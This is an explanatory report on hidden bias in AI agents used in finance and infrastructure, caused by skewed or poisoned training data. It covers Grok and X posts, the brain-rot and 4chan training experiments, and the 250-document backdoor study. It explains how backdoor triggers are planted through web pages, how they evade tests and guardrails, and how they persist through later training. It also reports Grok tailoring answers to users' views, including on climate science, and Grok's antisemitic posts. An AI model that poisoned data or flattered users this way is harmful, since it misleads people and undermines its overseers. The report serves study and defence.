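# Hidden bias from poisoned or skewed training data in AI agents used in critical infrastructure and finance

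## How training data shapes a model, and how the result can stay hidden

An AI model learns its behaviour from data. If the data are skewed, or if someone has tampered with them, the model can acquire a hidden bias, which is a tendency that its owner does not know about and that ordinary tests do not reveal. Hidden bias matters most in AI agents, which are language models that use tools to take actions such as making a payment or changing a setting. A biased agent working in a bank or a power grid can do harm before anyone notices the pattern.

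Suppose a bank uses an agent to approve or decline small-business loans based on each application and credit record. Before launch, the bank runs 10,000 old applications through the agent and finds that its decisions match those of experienced loan officers in 96% of cases, so it switches the agent on. But 400 of those applications came from a farming district whose businesses hardly appeared in the training data, and the agent wrongly declined 100 of them. Those errors lower the overall agreement rate by only one percentage point, but the agent would wrongly refuse loans to a quarter of the district's applicants. Each refusal looks sensible on its own because the agent cites a reason such as thin cash reserves.

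The bank is invented, but people in the industry share the concern. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists data poisoning in its catalogue of AI risks. Its examples include loan approval, credit scoring and trading, and it warns that the effects may stay hidden until a major failure.

### From text to weights

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how strongly the model's internal units affect one another. Training sets the weights automatically, and working out from them what rules or opinions the model has learned is a research problem.

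Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers collect text, mostly from the web, filter out duplicates and some of the harmful material, and train the model to predict each word from the words before it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a model goes through billions or trillions of examples in this stage, over weeks or months. At each step, the model assigns a probability *p* to the word that actually came next. The penalty is −log *p*, which is about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1 and about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty. If 80 out of 100 texts continue a phrase in the same way, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives that continuation a probability of 0.8. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportions in its sample, even if they differ from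 those in the world.

The same procedure passes on opinions and manner. Here are two made-up beginnings of a sentence:

> In March the central bank raised its interest rate to …
>
> So the central bank has done it again, and guess who ends up paying …

A model needs a fact to continue the first line well and a grievance and a tone of voice to continue the second, and it gets a lower penalty in the same way for supplying either. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), writing for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, make a similar argument in *The Persona Selection Model*. They point out that predicting the worked solution of 347 × 28 takes multiplication, and predicting a web forum takes simulating the people on it, with their goals, writing styles and dispositions. They propose that pretraining leaves a model with a repertoire of characters and that later training refines one of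 them, the assistant whom users meet. They are unsure how complete this account is, but the narrower point that good prediction takes outlook and manner as well as facts does not depend on it.

After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model by continuing its training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as example answers in the style they want or a bank's past loan decisions. Because the dataset is small, each example can have more influence. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, a person or an automatic check scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores can introduce a slant even if none of the text is slanted. For example, if raters reward confidence in answers about investments, the model becomes more confident whether or not the investments are good.

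Different firms often carry out these stages. A bank will usually build on a model that another firm pretrained on data the bank cannot inspect, and it cannot rely on its own fine-tuning to remove problems introduced earlier. Later training sometimes does remove them. According to *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025), tampered examples from one round of fine-tuning may lose their influence when developers next train the model on people's preferences. But *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites cases in which planted behaviours persisted through customers' fine-tuning and extra safety training.

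### Weights, instructions and retrieval

A slanted answer can come from the system prompt rather than from training. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator adds and the software places ahead of each request. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a prompt that tells the model it is a helpful financial assistant. If a bank added a line asking the model to favour the bank's own funds, the advice could tilt from the next request onwards. The weights, which hold what the model learned in training, would stay the same until somebody trained or edited the model again.

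Many systems also use retrieval, which means fetching documents or posts while answering. In another example from Vassilev and colleagues, a user asks about a company's finances, the software finds documents on the company's quarterly results and adds them to the model's input, and the model uses them to reply. Operators like retrieval because it lets them update the information a system uses without retraining the model. But a forged or one-sided document retrieved this way can slant an answer without changing the model's weights.

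The remedy depends on whether the bias comes from the model's instructions, the sources it retrieves or its weights. An operator can quickly rewrite bad instructions or remove a bad source so that it doesn't affect later answers. Neither step removes a bias in the weights. Adding an instruction to counter it may suppress it in the cases the operator anticipated, but the tendency remains in others. Removing it requires further training on different data or switching to a different model, and a bank that rents its model from a supplier may only be able to switch.

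To find the source of a slant, an engineer can ask the system the same questions with retrieval switched off, and then with the instructions blanked out as well. Any slant that remains most likely comes from the weights. The test is useful but can mislead, because the parts interact. A model with a learned bias against one newspaper may discount that paper's articles whenever retrieval brings them up, so the slant appears only with retrieval on. A fetched page can also contain text that works as an instruction, because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, as Vassilev and colleagues explain.

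### Skewed data, poisoned data and backdoors

Suppose a program that monitors a power grid has learned to overlook the early signs of a failing transformer. The sensor records used to train it may have come from a network where that kind of failure never happened, or somebody may have altered a few influential records so that the program would miss it. Hershkovitz (2026) imagines the second scenario in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies. The program might behave identically in both cases.

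Training data is skewed when it is unrepresentative or slanted without anyone intending an attack, for example because records happen to leave something out. Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training data to change what a model learns. Hershkovitz also uses "poisoning" for tampering with sources that a system only retrieves from, but limiting the term to training data helps keep the remedies separate. Both skew and poisoning call for better data, but an operator who finds poisoning must also find out who had access, what else they changed, and which other models used the same files. Answering these questions requires provenance, the record of where data or a model came from and who has changed it.

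Security specialists tend to separate deliberate poisoning from flaws that arise without an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues leave the second kind out of their taxonomy. Joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the US National Security Agency and other bodies treats maliciously modified data and data drift as separate risks. Drift occurs when conditions change after training, for example when interest rates rise after a loan model was trained on years of low rates. An operator who has just noticed a strange pattern of refusals may not know which of these problems is the cause.

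Poisoning can produce either a standing bias, which affects every case of a certain kind, or a backdoor. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase in a payment reference. As an example of a standing bias, Hershkovitz describes a hypothetical model for flagging online radicalisation that performs normally for the population at large but, because of targeted poisoning, keeps marking posts from one minority as high-risk.

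| Flaw | Who causes it | When it shows | Which test could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing bias from skewed data | Nobody on purpose; it comes from the choice of sources or from who writes on a platform | Whenever a case of the affected kind comes up | A comparison of results between groups, over many decisions |
| Standing bias from poisoned data | An attacker who can add or alter training data | Whenever a case of the affected kind comes up | The same comparison; provenance records may show that somebody interfered |
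| Backdoor | An attacker, through the data or by changing the weights directly | Only when the trigger is present | A test that includes the trigger, or a search of the model for signs of one |

Ordinary acceptance tests are poor at finding any of these flaws. An average hides the standing bias, as it did with the farming district. A test may never trigger a backdoor. If the trigger appears in one input in a million, a test of 10,000 ordinary cases has about a 1% chance of containing it, and an attacker can choose a far rarer trigger. Hershkovitz notes that a well-designed attack leaves accuracy high on clean test data, so a poisoned model can pass every routine check and receive full approval. Cleaning the data beforehand can make tampering even harder to detect by removing small irregularities that might have revealed it.

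An attacker may not need to break into anything, because developers gather training text from the open web, where anyone can publish, and a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. It is less clear whether anyone has done this to a language model in commercial use. Hershkovitz calls attacks on the successive training stages "largely theoretical in deployed LLMs" (large language models), but opens the same memorandum by saying that data poisoning is no longer hypothetical. The stronger statement is based on a wider set of cases, including an early chatbot, a medical dosing model and manipulation of Wikipedia. For the language models behind today's agents, the cautious statement is safer, although a backdoor that nobody has triggered would not appear in any list of incidents.

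### Guardrails and agents

Developers often add an output guardrail, a filter or second model that examines a system's answers or actions one at a time and allows or blocks each before it takes effect. Some guardrails are fixed rules, such as a ceiling on payments. Others are language models that classify text as harmful or harmless. Both kinds suit dangers that can be recognised from a single answer or action, such as a customer's account number in a public reply or a transfer of the bank's entire reserves.

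A wrongful loan refusal has no such mark. The evidence of bias is a difference in refusal rates between districts, which a filter that checks one decision at a time cannot detect. Filters that are themselves models may also fail in the same places as the model they monitor, as Vassilev and colleagues warn. This could happen if both were trained on the same web text, because the filter would then treat an answer that reflects the text's bias as normal. A fixed rule avoids that problem. A ceiling on payments, for example, limits the damage whatever the cause, but a bad decision below the ceiling still goes through.

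Developers usually respond by layering safeguards. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how they combine safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring to limit the consequences if any one fails. Layering helps against a persistent bias only if at least one layer examines many decisions together.

Bias in a model matters more when the model runs as an agent, which means that software runs it in a loop. The software gives the model a goal, and the model's output names a tool and its inputs, such as a credit lookup for a certain firm. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the model's next input and repeats the process until the task is finished. A person using a chatbot reads the answer before deciding whether to act on it, but an agent's output may directly trigger a payment, a refusal letter or a new setting on a piece of equipment.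 A misreading early in the loop also becomes part of the input for every later step.

If the loan agent handles 200 applications every day, it makes about 6,000 decisions between monthly reviews. At the rate in the opening example, 60 of them would be wrongful refusals in the farming district. If the bank then uses those decisions as training data, the wrongful refusals become examples of how the bank lends. FINOS regards systems that keep learning from unvalidated data as especially vulnerable to poisoning, and unintended errors can re-enter the training data in the same way.

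If a bank has tested a model only as a chatbot, good results are weak evidence that the model will behave well as an agent. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same underlying model does as a chatbot.

Anyone who looks into a suspected hidden bias has three questions to settle:

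1. How did the data shape the model? This means finding out which data were involved, at what stage of training, and whether the slant is in the weights at all.
2. What did the filters see? A guardrail can only catch a flaw that is visible in the items it receives.
3. How did somebody find the flaw? Users may stumble on an odd habit, or a statistician may compare thousands of decisions. Auditors may go looking, in a black-box audit, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs, or in a white-box audit, which also reads its weights or internal activity.

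The third question needs some care because researchers often test such audits on models in which they have implanted a flaw, so they know what the audit should find. A bank that audits its own agent does not know whether the agent has a flaw, which makes a clean result much harder to interpret.

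## A social network as training source: Grok and the posts of X

X, formerly Twitter, supplies training data for Grok, a family of language models from Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk controls both, and Grok also answers users' questions on X. They are a good case for studying how much a platform's character affects a model trained on its posts. Posts on X are mostly short, and the site's software promotes the ones that draw reactions.

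The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on small models in which researchers controlled which posts each model was trained on. Grok is harder to study because outsiders see only its answers, which depend on its weights, xAI's instructions and the posts it retrieves.

### Small models trained on popular posts

"Brain rot" is a popular name for the supposed effect of consuming too much trivial online content. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether something similar happens to language models. They used four openly available assistant models: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B (the last number is the size in billions of weights). They continued pretraining each model on posts from a sample of one million, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 example instructions so that it would respond as an assistant again.

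The researchers defined junk in two ways. The first used only length and popularity. Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and no reactions. The second was based on content, with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelling posts as junk if they contained things like conspiracy theories, clickbait or boasts about an enviable life. Its labels matched those of human annotators 76% of the time. Each condition used about 1.22 million tokens, so the models were trained on different kinds of text but the same amount.

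The clearest results came from Llama with junk defined by engagement. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the model reasoned step by step and scored 72.1% after training only on control posts. It scored 71.2% with 20% junk in the mixture, 69.3% with 50%, 64.1% with 80%, and 57.2% with 100%. On a task from RULER, a test of how well models use long texts, the model had to pick out the most common words, and its score fell from 83.7 to 52.3.

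In most of the extra errors on the science questions, the model answered without reasoning first. Imitation of short posts does not fully explain this. When Xing and colleagues selected junk posts by length alone, the model gave no reasoning in 30% of its wrong answers. When they also selected for popularity, the figure was 75%, and the model gave more wrong answers overall. They do not know why popularity has this effect, but they note that the short, popular posts contained more anger and negative feeling than the control posts, which may explain it.

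Safety also got worse. On AdvBench, which measures how far a model goes along with harmful instructions, Llama's risk score was 68.0 out of 100 after the control posts and 88.8 after the junk. A mixture of half junk had already produced 89.0, so the score did not rise steadily with the dose. On a multiple-choice personality test about what the model would do in everyday situations, Llama scored 21.9 for narcissism after the control posts and 47.0 after the junk. Its psychopathy scores were 39.7 and 75.7, respectively.

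Llama's psychopathy score was 2.2 before any training on posts, so the long posts that nobody had reacted to accounted for about half of the rise. The other models do not show the same pattern. Qwen2.5 7B stayed close to zero throughout, and Qwen3 4B fell from 21.5 to 2.1 after training on junk. The finding that popular posts give a model a darker personality therefore rests largely on Llama.

The decline in reasoning is better supported, because all four models scored lower after training on junk posts than on control posts. But the headline figures are for Llama, the most sensitive of the four. Its score on ARC-Challenge with reasoning fell by 14.9 points, compared with 6.7 for the smallest Qwen model and 4.5 and 3.9 for the other two. Xing and colleagues summarise the effects with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the average difference between the junk and control groups divided by the spread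 of scores within the groups. They treat a *g* above 0.3 as more than trivial, but each group contains only four models of very different abilities, so such a value is weak evidence of how another model would respond.

The content-based definition produced weaker and less regular effects. Llama's science score fell from 76.6% to 67.7% when it was trained only on junk, but was 77.6% when better posts made up 20% of the training posts. Its narcissism score went down slightly.

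### X compared with ordinary web text

The engagement experiment compares two extremes of X, and a developer who collected posts without selecting them would get neither. Xing and colleagues therefore also trained Llama on randomly chosen posts and on text from C4, a filtered collection of ordinary web pages. They used the same amount of text and the same training steps each time.

| Llama 3 8B after further training on … | Science questions with reasoning (% correct) | Long-text tasks (RULER overall) | Risk on harmful instructions (AdvBench; lower is better) |
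|---|---|---|---|
| No further text | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Filtered web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Long posts without reactions | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Training on random posts and training on clean web pages each lowered the model's score on the science questions by about ten points, which suggests that much of the loss comes from this kind of further training, whatever the text. Random posts did worse than web pages on long texts and on harmful instructions. The long-text result is not very surprising, since half of the posts in the sample had 30 tokens or fewer and could teach a model little about long documents. The safety result is more troubling, because a developer could cause that kind of change while only trying to keep a model up to date.

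Repairing the damage was difficult. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned the junk-trained Llama on up to 50,000 example instructions, ten times the original number. In the best repaired models, the gap with the original model shrank only from 20 percentage points to 17.3 on the science questions, from about 23 to 9 on long texts, and from about 27 to 17 on harmful instructions. The researchers also showed the junk-trained model descriptions of its reasoning errors and asked it to try again. When Llama wrote the descriptions itself, it made even more mistakes, but with descriptions from GPT-4o-mini it eventually skipped its reasoning about as rarely as the original model.

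The effect of junk posts depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step adjusts the model's weights. At a tenth of the usual rate, the model's long-text score was 87.6 after training on junk, compared with 91.9 after training on control posts, although it also learned less from the posts. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, still lost five points on ARC-Challenge after training on junk, but the researchers report no control run at that size, so some of the loss may again reflect the extra training rather than the posts.

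No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment yet. It also doesn't show whether training on posts changes a model's opinions, the question that matters most for hidden bias, because Xing and colleagues tested only abilities, safety and personality. In the final stage of training, they gave each model nothing but posts, so the result applies most directly to a firm that keeps updating an existing model on social media, for example to follow market rumours. It applies less directly to a model that is trained on posts mixed with many other kinds of text during pretraining.

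### Bad data that makes a model easier to correct

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering toxic text out of pretraining data made models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising it. This matters for any firm that wants its model to detect abuse or threats.

Li, Chen and colleagues deliberately added toxic text to training data in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). They pretrained a series of models with about one billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive discussions. The share of 4chan posts ranged from zero to 25% in steps of five percentage points. With more 4chan text, the models produced more toxic language when nothing was done to reduce it, and they also became better at telling toxic text from harmless text.

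The researchers then tried to suppress the toxicity. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in the space of its internal activity, so an engineer can push the activity away from the toxicity direction while the model writes. If that direction overlaps with those for unrelated concepts, the push disturbs them too. Li and colleagues measure the overlap for concept *i* as the largest value of |*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*| over all other concepts *j*, where each *v* is a direction of length one. The value is zero if the concept's direction overlaps with no other, and one if at least one other concept lies along the same line. In a tiny test network, the overlap for a rare feature fell as they added more examples of it.

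The results from the larger models were consistent with this idea. Simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of models trained partly on 4chan text. After steering, those models also produced less toxic text than similarly steered models trained only on clean data. The benefit held only up to a certain share of 4chan text, and Li and colleagues say that 25% is more than they would recommend.

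Li and colleagues' result does not really conflict with the brain-rot study, because the methods differed. Li and colleagues mixed the bad text into pretraining from the start, kept all of the clean text, and then corrected the model for a flaw they already knew about. Xing and colleagues trained on the posts last and tried general repairs. Hostile posts in Grok's pretraining data could therefore make hostility easier for xAI to control, provided that xAI looks for it, but this kind of correction would not reach a slant that nobody looks for.

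### What xAI discloses about Grok's training

When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it published no training datasets and no model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had not publicly disclosed any safety testing either. In December, xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that the company argued its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public". CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by an advocacy group that supports the law, records that the case had reached an appeals court by mid-2026.

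A little more detail has since come out under the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. xAI's *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5* (2026) lists "social media posts" among the sources, along with scientific texts, legal documents, source code and data from users and contractors. A month later, xAI's *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5 update for Grok 4.6* (2026) identified them as posts from X. Both summaries give the amount of text only as more than 10 trillion tokens, the top band on the form. In a blog post, *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Maynard points out that such bands group very different models together.

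Grok's training data includes posts from X, but their share is unknown and could be large or tiny. Ten trillion tokens is about eight million times the amount of text used to train each model in the brain-rot experiment. xAI may also give the posts extra weight or filter them heavily. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* describes further influences after pretraining, through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with scores from people and from automatically generated signals. Nobody outside the company can use records like these to trace a particular opinion in Grok's answers back to posts on X.

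### Grok's measured political slant

Outsiders can still test Grok's answers. The most detailed test is *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), which ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, including Grok 4.3. In most of them the scripted user first revealed a political view through small talk, then asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models from other developers scored the replies from 0 to 10.

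Grok took no position in 85% of its answers about abortion. In the rest, its average position ranged from about 4 for strongly liberal users to nearly 0 (a complete ban) for strongly conservative ones. Grok was also the only system whose answers on gun control shifted with the user's views on abortion, although the user had not mentioned gun control before.

The climate change result is more serious for practical work because the evidence supports a right answer. On a scale where 10 means that warming is serious and caused by humans, Grok averaged 9.64 when it knew nothing about the user. Its average fell to 6.78 with strongly sceptical users, and about a quarter of its answers to sceptics called the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. Even with users who strongly accepted the science, the average fell to 8.35. Four of the other five systems stayed close to 10 for all users.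 An insurer that used a model to price flood risk would need it to give every user the same answer.

Studies with other methods also place Grok to the right of its competitors. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared the positions of six models on 107 propositions from Swedish politics, and Grok's differed most from the rest. On a scale where higher numbers mean more support, for example, Grok scored +1.55 on deporting people with dual citizenship, while the others averaged +0.68. It was also more favorable than the others to prison for children and life sentences for teenagers.

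Grok also writes Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared Grokipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's. For nine in ten Republicans but only about half of the Democrats, the Grokipedia version read as if a more conservative author had written it. The politicians' own ideology explained the difference, because Grokipedia moved the most liberal politicians further left and the most conservative further right. Biographies of Republicans in races where Musk's political committee had spent money showed no extra shift. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which used four language models as judges, found that Grokipedia favoured most politicians, especially those on the economic right, and was less kind to those with socially liberal views. The paper does not claim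 that its measure of bias is absolute.

A model can be to the right of other models without being to the right of the public. Timoneda cites a study in which 25 of 26 models fell in the left-libertarian quarter of a standard political questionnaire, so a model could differ from its competitors by being closer to the centre. The climate result and the finding that Grok treats liberal and conservative users differently do not depend on comparing Grok with other models.

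The history of Grok's releases suggests that posts on X are at most part of the explanation for these slants. According to Timoneda, an early audit in 2023 found that Grok leaned left, xAI then promised to make it more neutral, and by 2025 its answers to a fixed set of questions had moved to the right. He also compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 using the same scripts. Grok 3 shifted towards users on both sides of the abortion question, with an average of 9.2 for strongly liberal users. Grok 4.3 averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 for strongly liberal users but still accommodated conservatives. Such changes between releases point to the later training stages, which cost a developer much less to redo than pretraining. But the posts on X may also have changed, and Timoneda says that outsiders usually cannot tell which step produced a behaviour.

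He talked to Grok through xAI's programming interface rather than the app or X, so the app's standing instructions are a less likely cause, although a company can also add instructions or filters to a programming interface. The cause of the Grokipedia results is even harder to identify, because an encyclopedia article depends on the model, the instructions for writing it and the sources the system consults.

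The comparison of releases also shows how a standard test can miss a change. Many audits score a refusal as a neutral 5. By that method, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 on abortion and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72, so both look centrist. A firm that checked only the average before installing the new version would have seen almost no change, even though the system had stopped accommodating one group of users while still accommodating the other.

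### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

In July 2025 Grok published racist and antisemitic comments on X. It also began calling itself "MechaHitler", according to a news report cited in *PoliticsBench* (2026), a test of models' political values. People who saw the comments could easily have concluded that Grok had learned this behavior from the worst posts on X during training.

In a public apology that month, xAI gave a different explanation. It blamed an update to the software around the chatbot, which it said had made Grok susceptible to extremist views in users' posts, and said the underlying language model was not the cause. If that is right, the fault lay in the instructions and in the posts supplied to the model while it was answering. Outsiders cannot check this account by rerunning the system as it was that week.

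*Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of how to audit models for ideological bias, includes a copy of xAI's instructions for Grok 4. They show that the system could look up X users, their posts and linked pages. The instructions also tell the model to reject any vulgar earlier output of its own that appears in search results, and to rely on its own knowledge and values even when the results are about Grok. These rules would have little purpose if retrieved posts could not affect the answers. Without them, an offensive reply could attract comments, a later search could retrieve both, and the model could treat them as evidence of how Grok behaves.

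Retrieval also let particular people influence Grok's answers. Grok 4 weighed posts by X users, including Musk, when answering, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. An owner's latest opinions can reach users that way.

The weights still played some part, since a model can only write such posts if its training has given it the material. Another model might have produced something milder from the same instructions and posts, but nobody outside xAI could make that comparison. In Timoneda's test a year later, Grok 4.3 condemned Nazism every time, even to users who had expressed sympathy for it and kept pressing, which is some evidence against a lasting tendency. But Grok 4.3 was a newer model, accessed by a different route, so we can infer little from the test about what the 2025 weights contained.

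If xAI's explanation is right, the incident was an easier kind of failure to deal with, because everyone could see it and the company could stop it by changing software. By contrast, the shift in how Grok treats liberal and conservative users came to light only because a researcher had kept conversations from an older version.

### Grok in the US government

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for US federal agencies, examined Grok-4 and found it "sycophantic and susceptible to corruption by biased data" and below the safety expectations for general federal use. The Wall Street Journal reported the finding, and The News International's *Elon Musk's Grok faces scrutiny from federal agencies amid Pentagon-Anthropic standoff* relayed some of the wording. The New Republic's *Trump Team Finally Realizes Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Is a Disaster*, which also retells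 the story, adds that a warning from the head of the agency reached the White House. The New Republic is openly hostile to Musk, but the two outlets agree on the substance.

Independent tests support the first part of the verdict. Timoneda included a question with nothing at stake, whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and Grok's answers moved further towards the user's taste than any other system's. The phrase "corruption by biased data" is less clear. It could mean that slanted training data had affected the model's weights, or that false documents given to the model easily swayed its answers. The press accounts do not make clear which the GSA found.

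The Department of Defense took a more favourable view. In September 2026 it made Grok for Government and a version of ChatGPT available to its three million staff. In a press release quoted in TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'*, the department promised "immediate productivity gains" in work such as market research and supply-chain management. It was a customer announcing a purchase, and it gave no test results to support the claim.

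The systems behind the consumer products do not analyse what staff type into the government versions. This protects confidential documents but does not affect what the model learned before deployment. If the government version uses the same weights as the public one, it will also have any slant the public one learned. TechRadar calls the two products custom variants but does not describe any change to their training.

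Elsewhere in the government, few people seem to use Grok. In the federal inventory of AI uses for 2025, Reuters found more than 400 entries that named a supplier. Three involved Grok or xAI, compared with 234 for technology based on OpenAI's models, 33 for Google's parent company and 26 for Anthropic. Price is very unlikely to be the reason, because an agency pays 42 cents for access. The inventory leaves out the Pentagon, and many agencies left the supplier's name blank, so the true number of Grok uses may be higher.

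The known uses are modest. The Energy Department's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory began piloting Grok at the end of June 2025, days before the antisemitic posts. Staff have used it to answer general questions, summarise information and create documents, according to FedScoop's *An Energy Department-run national lab is piloting xAI's Grok*. The department was still doing its pre-deployment testing and impact assessment when it published its inventory. The Department of Health and Human Services listed Grok's maker among the suppliers for first drafts of documents and for managing social media posts. An advocate from the consumer group Public Citizen told FedScoop that Grok's biases could enter such summaries, which is a plausible prediction rather than an observed case.

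Companies have not widely adopted Grok either. Netskope, a firm that monitors its corporate customers' web traffic, told Reuters that only two in every 1,000 users at those companies used Grok, down from a peak of five. The figure covers businesses in general, so it is weak evidence of how much banks or utilities use Grok.

xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* states that the model is not intended to make high-stakes decisions in finance or safety-critical systems without human oversight and checks by experts in the field. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) contains a similar restriction. A person who reviews loan decisions or grid settings one at a time would satisfy this wording, but would miss the same biases as an output guardrail.

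## Planted web pages: the 250-document experiment and the Pravda network

xAI chose to train Grok on posts from X, but an outsider can also plant text on the open web and hope that developers collect it. Researchers have measured how much planted text this would take by poisoning models of their own. Outside the laboratory, the best-known suspect is Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites.

### A fixed number of documents

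Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining data assumed that an attacker controls a certain percentage of the text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether a fixed number of documents is enough. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. In each of these eight set-ups they planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and they ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

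The poisoned documents began like ordinary ones, then contained a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish. They were meant to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average of the penalty −log *p* over a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the text is as hard to predict as if each token were chosen from ten equally likely options. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably degraded.

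The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, where the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model, but this did not protect it.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model, or about one token in every 620,000. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, an inspector who read 10,000 documents chosen at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing any of the 250.

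The difference between needing a fixed number of poisoned documents and needing a fixed share of the training data matters because training sets keep growing. If an attacker needed 0.1% of the text, poisoning the smallest model would take about 7,000 documents of this length, and poisoning the largest would take about 155,000. A developer could then make attacks harder by collecting more data. If 250 documents are always enough, collecting more data doesn't make attacks harder, and it gives an attacker more places to plant text. But nobody has shown that the number stays at 250 for commercial models, which can be trained on far more text. Grok 4.5 was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, according to its summary, at least 38 times the largest amount in the experiment.

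This may happen because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so nothing the model learns from it conflicts with the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean text. In a further experiment, the researchers took Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion weights, from halfway through its pretraining and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when their share varied from 0.1% to 5%. But when the researchers put many poisoned examples in the same training step, the model needed more of them. They suspect that it has to adjust its weights on poisoned text a certain number of times in succession.

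The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch languages, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000 or 100,000 examples. If a bank fine-tunes a model on its own records, a few dozen bad entries could therefore matter even in a large dataset.

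An attacker who publishes 250 documents will not get all of them into a training set. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text that outsiders add to other people's web pages would reach the training data. They simulated the insertions and followed the text through the steps that produce Dolma 3, an open training dataset. They estimated that each attempt has a 0.13% chance of getting a poisoned page into the data, so an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to place 250 pages. They consider that feasible, but they did not try it on live sites, and a commercial developer may filter its data differently.

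They also tested having a language model rewrite web text before training, as some developers now do. Rewriting removed the gibberish poison, but about two-thirds of the planted claims that one thing is better than another kept their meaning because they resembled ordinary content.

### What later training removed

When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia models on clean text only, the backdoor faded slowly. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data, but they had too few cases to explain the differences. In one run, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further reduction took much more clean training than the one before.

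Training on clean data also made this backdoor more precise. Just after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to a phrase that only resembled the trigger. These false activations soon stopped, while the response to the real trigger lasted longer, so a tester would be less likely to find the backdoor by chance. Standard tests did not reveal poisoning either. On eight of them, a poisoned Pythia model scored within about one percentage point of the clean one.

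Fine-tuning worked much better. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on about 100 examples of German questions with English answers, and the success rate of its language switch fell below 30%. Similar training brought Pythia's close to zero. But those examples targeted the behaviour that the researchers had planted. Developers who don't know what an attacker has planted must rely on general safety training, which may not cover it, or on methods that search a model for triggers. The researchers did not test whether the gibberish backdoors would survive the full training that a commercial assistant receives.

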